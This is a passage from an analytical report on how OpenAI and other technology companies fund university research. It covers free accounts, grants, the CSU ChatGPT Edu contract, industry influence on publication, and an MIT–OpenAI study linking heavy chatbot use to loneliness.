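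Free accounts are a larger version of the same idea. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers in July 2026, it planned to give 100,000 people one year of access roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription. OpenAI described this as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027. At list price, the accounts would come to $240 million (100,000 × 12 × $200), not counting collaborators. Axios did not report how OpenAI values the accounts, but if OpenAI uses the list price, very little of the commitment would be cash. This calculation applies only to the original plan, because the awards OpenAI announced in November are for ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription.

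OpenAI also runs open calls. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 responses to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026). The cash averages about $71,000 per project for six months' work. Little of the cash goes to universities. Ten recipients are think tanks or other non-profits, such as the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Two are universities, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Yonsei University in South Korea, and the other two are a Brazilian mathematics institute and the University of São Paulo's teaching hospital. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) describes the awards as support for think tanks.

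The OpenAI Economic Research Exchange is aimed more directly at academics. In its June request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant and access to data on how people use its products. Projects last from two to 12 months, so the cash ranges from $40,000 to $115,000. The first cohort has 14 projects, none of them led from MIT.

Researchers in the Exchange stay at their universities, but OpenAI separately brings some academics into the company. It says three professors work there part-time as economists in residence, and three doctoral students, one of them from MIT, are visiting researchers.

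Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, is giving the MIT Transit Lab $2.1 million over three years, along with free help from Google's engineers, to build an open-source AI platform for public transport control rooms (Brehm, 2026, *MIT Transit Lab to develop an AI platform for public transit agencies*). That is $700,000 a year, about six times the maximum for a 12-month Exchange project, but the Transit Lab has to build a working system, while an Exchange project mainly analyses data. Michigan's NextGenAI competition, which has a limit of $100,000 for 12 months, is more comparable to the Exchange.

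### When the university pays the company

Money also flows from universities to OpenAI. The California State University system (CSU), a founding partner in NextGenAI, signed a contract for ChatGPT Edu on 17 January 2025, about six weeks before OpenAI announced the research programme. The order form in CSU's contract with OpenAI sets a total price of $16.92 million:

- $1.92 million for 40,000 users from January to June 2025
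- $15 million for 500,000 users from July 2025 to June 2026.

CSU therefore paid $8 per user per month in the first period and $2.50 in the second. The contract prohibits OpenAI from training models on CSU's content. It also prohibits CSU from using ChatGPT's output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's, with some exceptions. CSU did not put the contract out to competitive bidding, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026).

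The contract did not renew automatically, but CSU renewed it in May 2026. CSU will pay $13 million a year for three years, can cancel annually, and can have up to 675,000 users, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. At full use, that is about $1.60 per user per month. Actual use has been much lower, as about 47% of staff and students had activated their accounts, according to EdSource reporting cited in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026).

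The renewal was controversial because CSU was facing $144 million in budget cuts. Faculty members had petitioned the university to cancel the contract, arguing that ChatGPT Edu was not designed for education, according to Local News Matters (2026). Other faculty members defended the renewal, saying that cancelling would leave students without a subscription to use the limited free version and would make the university's data less secure.

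If CSU keeps the contract for the full term, it will have paid OpenAI almost $56 million over four and a half years, more than the $50 million OpenAI committed to all 15 NextGenAI institutions together. The payments mainly cover teaching and everyday use, so they are not a refund of research money, and there is no public evidence that either deal depended on the other. But because OpenAI is both a donor and a major supplier to CSU, the university has two reasons to stay on good terms with it.

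### Why universities accept

Universities cannot build the most capable models themselves. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and argues that even the top research universities cannot match companies' computing power. Credits let researchers use models that their universities could not afford to train. The Exchange offers information that researchers cannot buy elsewhere, because only OpenAI holds detailed records of how people use ChatGPT.

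Public funding has also become less dependable in the United States. *Science under Threat* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the federal government began checking the research it funds for words it wanted researchers to avoid. Company support gives a university an alternative for some projects, although it is unclear whether this led any institution to join NextGenAI.

### How common is company funding?

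Concern about the technology industry's role in academic research predates ChatGPT. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compared the industry's influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health research. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they found that most of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point received money from a large technology company or worked for one. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies' lead in computing power, data and skilled staff was giving them growing influence over AI research.

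*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) gives a more recent count. It uses funding information, mostly from acknowledgements, for about 49,800 papers presented at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies supported 51% of papers, compared with 10% for companies.

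Company-funded papers were disproportionately influential. About 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. Company money may have improved the research, but companies may also have picked researchers whose work would have attracted attention anyway. Citation counts cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the findings were biased.

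Acknowledgements also leave out many ties to industry. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had a tie recent enough to count under the journal's disclosure rules, but only 20% of the papers included enough information for a reader to identify a link.

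The 49% measures more than funding, because a tie could also mean employment or a joint paper with a company's staff. The study also covers a different field from AI, though Google and Microsoft are active in both. If AI researchers disclose their ties just as rarely, the true share of company-supported papers could be well above the 9% that Gnewuch and Ruas found for 2022.

### Topics and the choice of projects

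A company can shape a field without interfering in any study, by funding researchers whose honest work already tends to suit its interests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection".

Suppose half of the researchers studying chatbots run short experiments, which tend to miss harms that build up over years. If a company funds only that half, they will publish more and advance faster. The published evidence will shift towards finding no harm, even though nobody has changed a conclusion to please the company.

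The best evidence for this kind of influence comes from other industries. Researchers with funding from soft drink companies were much more likely to conclude that there was no clear link between sugar and obesity. The evidence for technology companies is weaker. In the social media study, papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. The other three groups of topics showed no clear imbalance. The pattern is consistent with companies favouring research on users over research on their products, but scientists who study users may have had more reason to work with companies.

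OpenAI told Axios that its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". That fairly describes free accounts, which researchers can use for almost any question, but not the Exchange, where OpenAI judges proposals partly on their relevance to its own priorities. Those priorities do include job losses, market concentration and the people who fail to benefit from AI, and findings on any of these could embarrass the company.

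Among the NextGenAI campuses with published procedures, the opportunity for this kind of selection is greatest at Michigan, where OpenAI shares the final decision.

### Dependence on one company's tools

At NextGenAI's launch, TechSpot pointed out that participants would be encouraged to use OpenAI's own products, and that teaching students to be fluent in AI would help OpenAI's business. A research group that builds its software and methods around one company's models has to spend time and money to switch, and is vulnerable if the company raises prices or withdraws a model.

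Universities can limit the problem by keeping other options open, as MIT does with Parley.

Many researchers who study AI itself want access to a model's training data and its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Free accounts provide neither. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, while researchers argue that it makes results harder to reproduce and limits independent safety testing. Researchers who pay full price for an account get the same restricted access, so company funding does not cause this problem, but giving away more accounts does not solve it either.

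### Control of publication

The Exchange has unusually detailed public terms. Researchers keep control of study design and analysis, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement to use OpenAI's data and share their interim findings with the company's economists. They must also coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path".

OpenAI gives four purposes for the review: accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are reasonable when a company shares confidential data, but the fourth is vague enough to cover a disagreement over how to present an unwelcome result. The request for proposals does not specify whether OpenAI can block a paper or how long a review can take, and leaves the binding terms to individual contracts. MGAIC's commitment to release all results openly is much clearer.

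OpenAI's economic research team, which runs the Exchange, has faced complaints about what it publishes. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 after writing to colleagues about a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on WIRED's reporting. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

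These accounts are mostly anonymous, concern OpenAI's employees and predate the Exchange. They are a good reason for academics to get a written guarantee of their right to publish, but they do not show that OpenAI has suppressed a university study.

### Self-censorship

A researcher may also avoid a topic without being asked to, for fear of losing the next grant. This is hard to detect because studies that never start leave no record.

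*Science under Threat* offers indirect evidence, because it concerns public money. After the US government began looking for certain words, economists at universities that depended more on federal funding used those words less in work on gender, race and the environment. The change also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal grants, so researchers seem to have responded to their university's dependence on federal funding as well as their own.

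The same thing could happen at a university that relied heavily on OpenAI, although OpenAI has not announced a list of unwelcome words. A university with several funders may also feel freer to ignore the wishes of any one of them, including the government.

### A study of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI

One collaboration at MIT produced findings that were awkward for OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues tested how four weeks of using ChatGPT affected users' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

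The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

Seven of the 11 authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. The two organisations obtained ethics approval together. OpenAI removed personal information from the conversations before passing them to MIT, so the MIT team relied on the company for its data. The researchers registered their questions and hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient result without anyone noticing.

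The paper's acknowledgements list no funder, and there is no sign that NextGenAI or MGAIC supported the work. Participants received $100 each for finishing, or about $98,000 in total for the final sample, but the paper does not identify who paid them.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, even after adjusting for their starting scores. They also showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The differences were small. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use, a typical difference between participants, was associated with a 0.10-point increase in emotional dependence on a five-point scale.

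This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants chose how long to use it beyond the five-minute minimum. People who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk to it more. At the same level of use, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but these advantages faded with heavier use.

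A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that very heavy use was also associated with more signs of dependence outside the experiment. It drew on automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. OpenAI staff were the primary authors and the MIT researchers were contributors. Only OpenAI could have supplied the data.

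OpenAI and the Media Lab announced both studies in a joint post, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The post's findings began with the reassuring point that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. The general link between longer daily use and worse outcomes came near the end of the fifth point, whereas Fang and colleagues put it in their abstract. Journalists still noticed the link, and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists headlines such as New Atlas's "Heavy ChatGPT use tied to loneliness and emotional dependence".

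OpenAI has, at least once, helped academics study possible harms from its main product and put its name to unwelcome results. This case cannot show how often that happens, because the public would probably never hear of a study the company declined to support.

The study also cannot show which questions the researchers would have asked without OpenAI. For example, the experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not test whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and there is no evidence that OpenAI was responsible for it. OpenAI staff also co-authored the study, so it is a poor guide to NextGenAI projects in which the company only provides credits or money.
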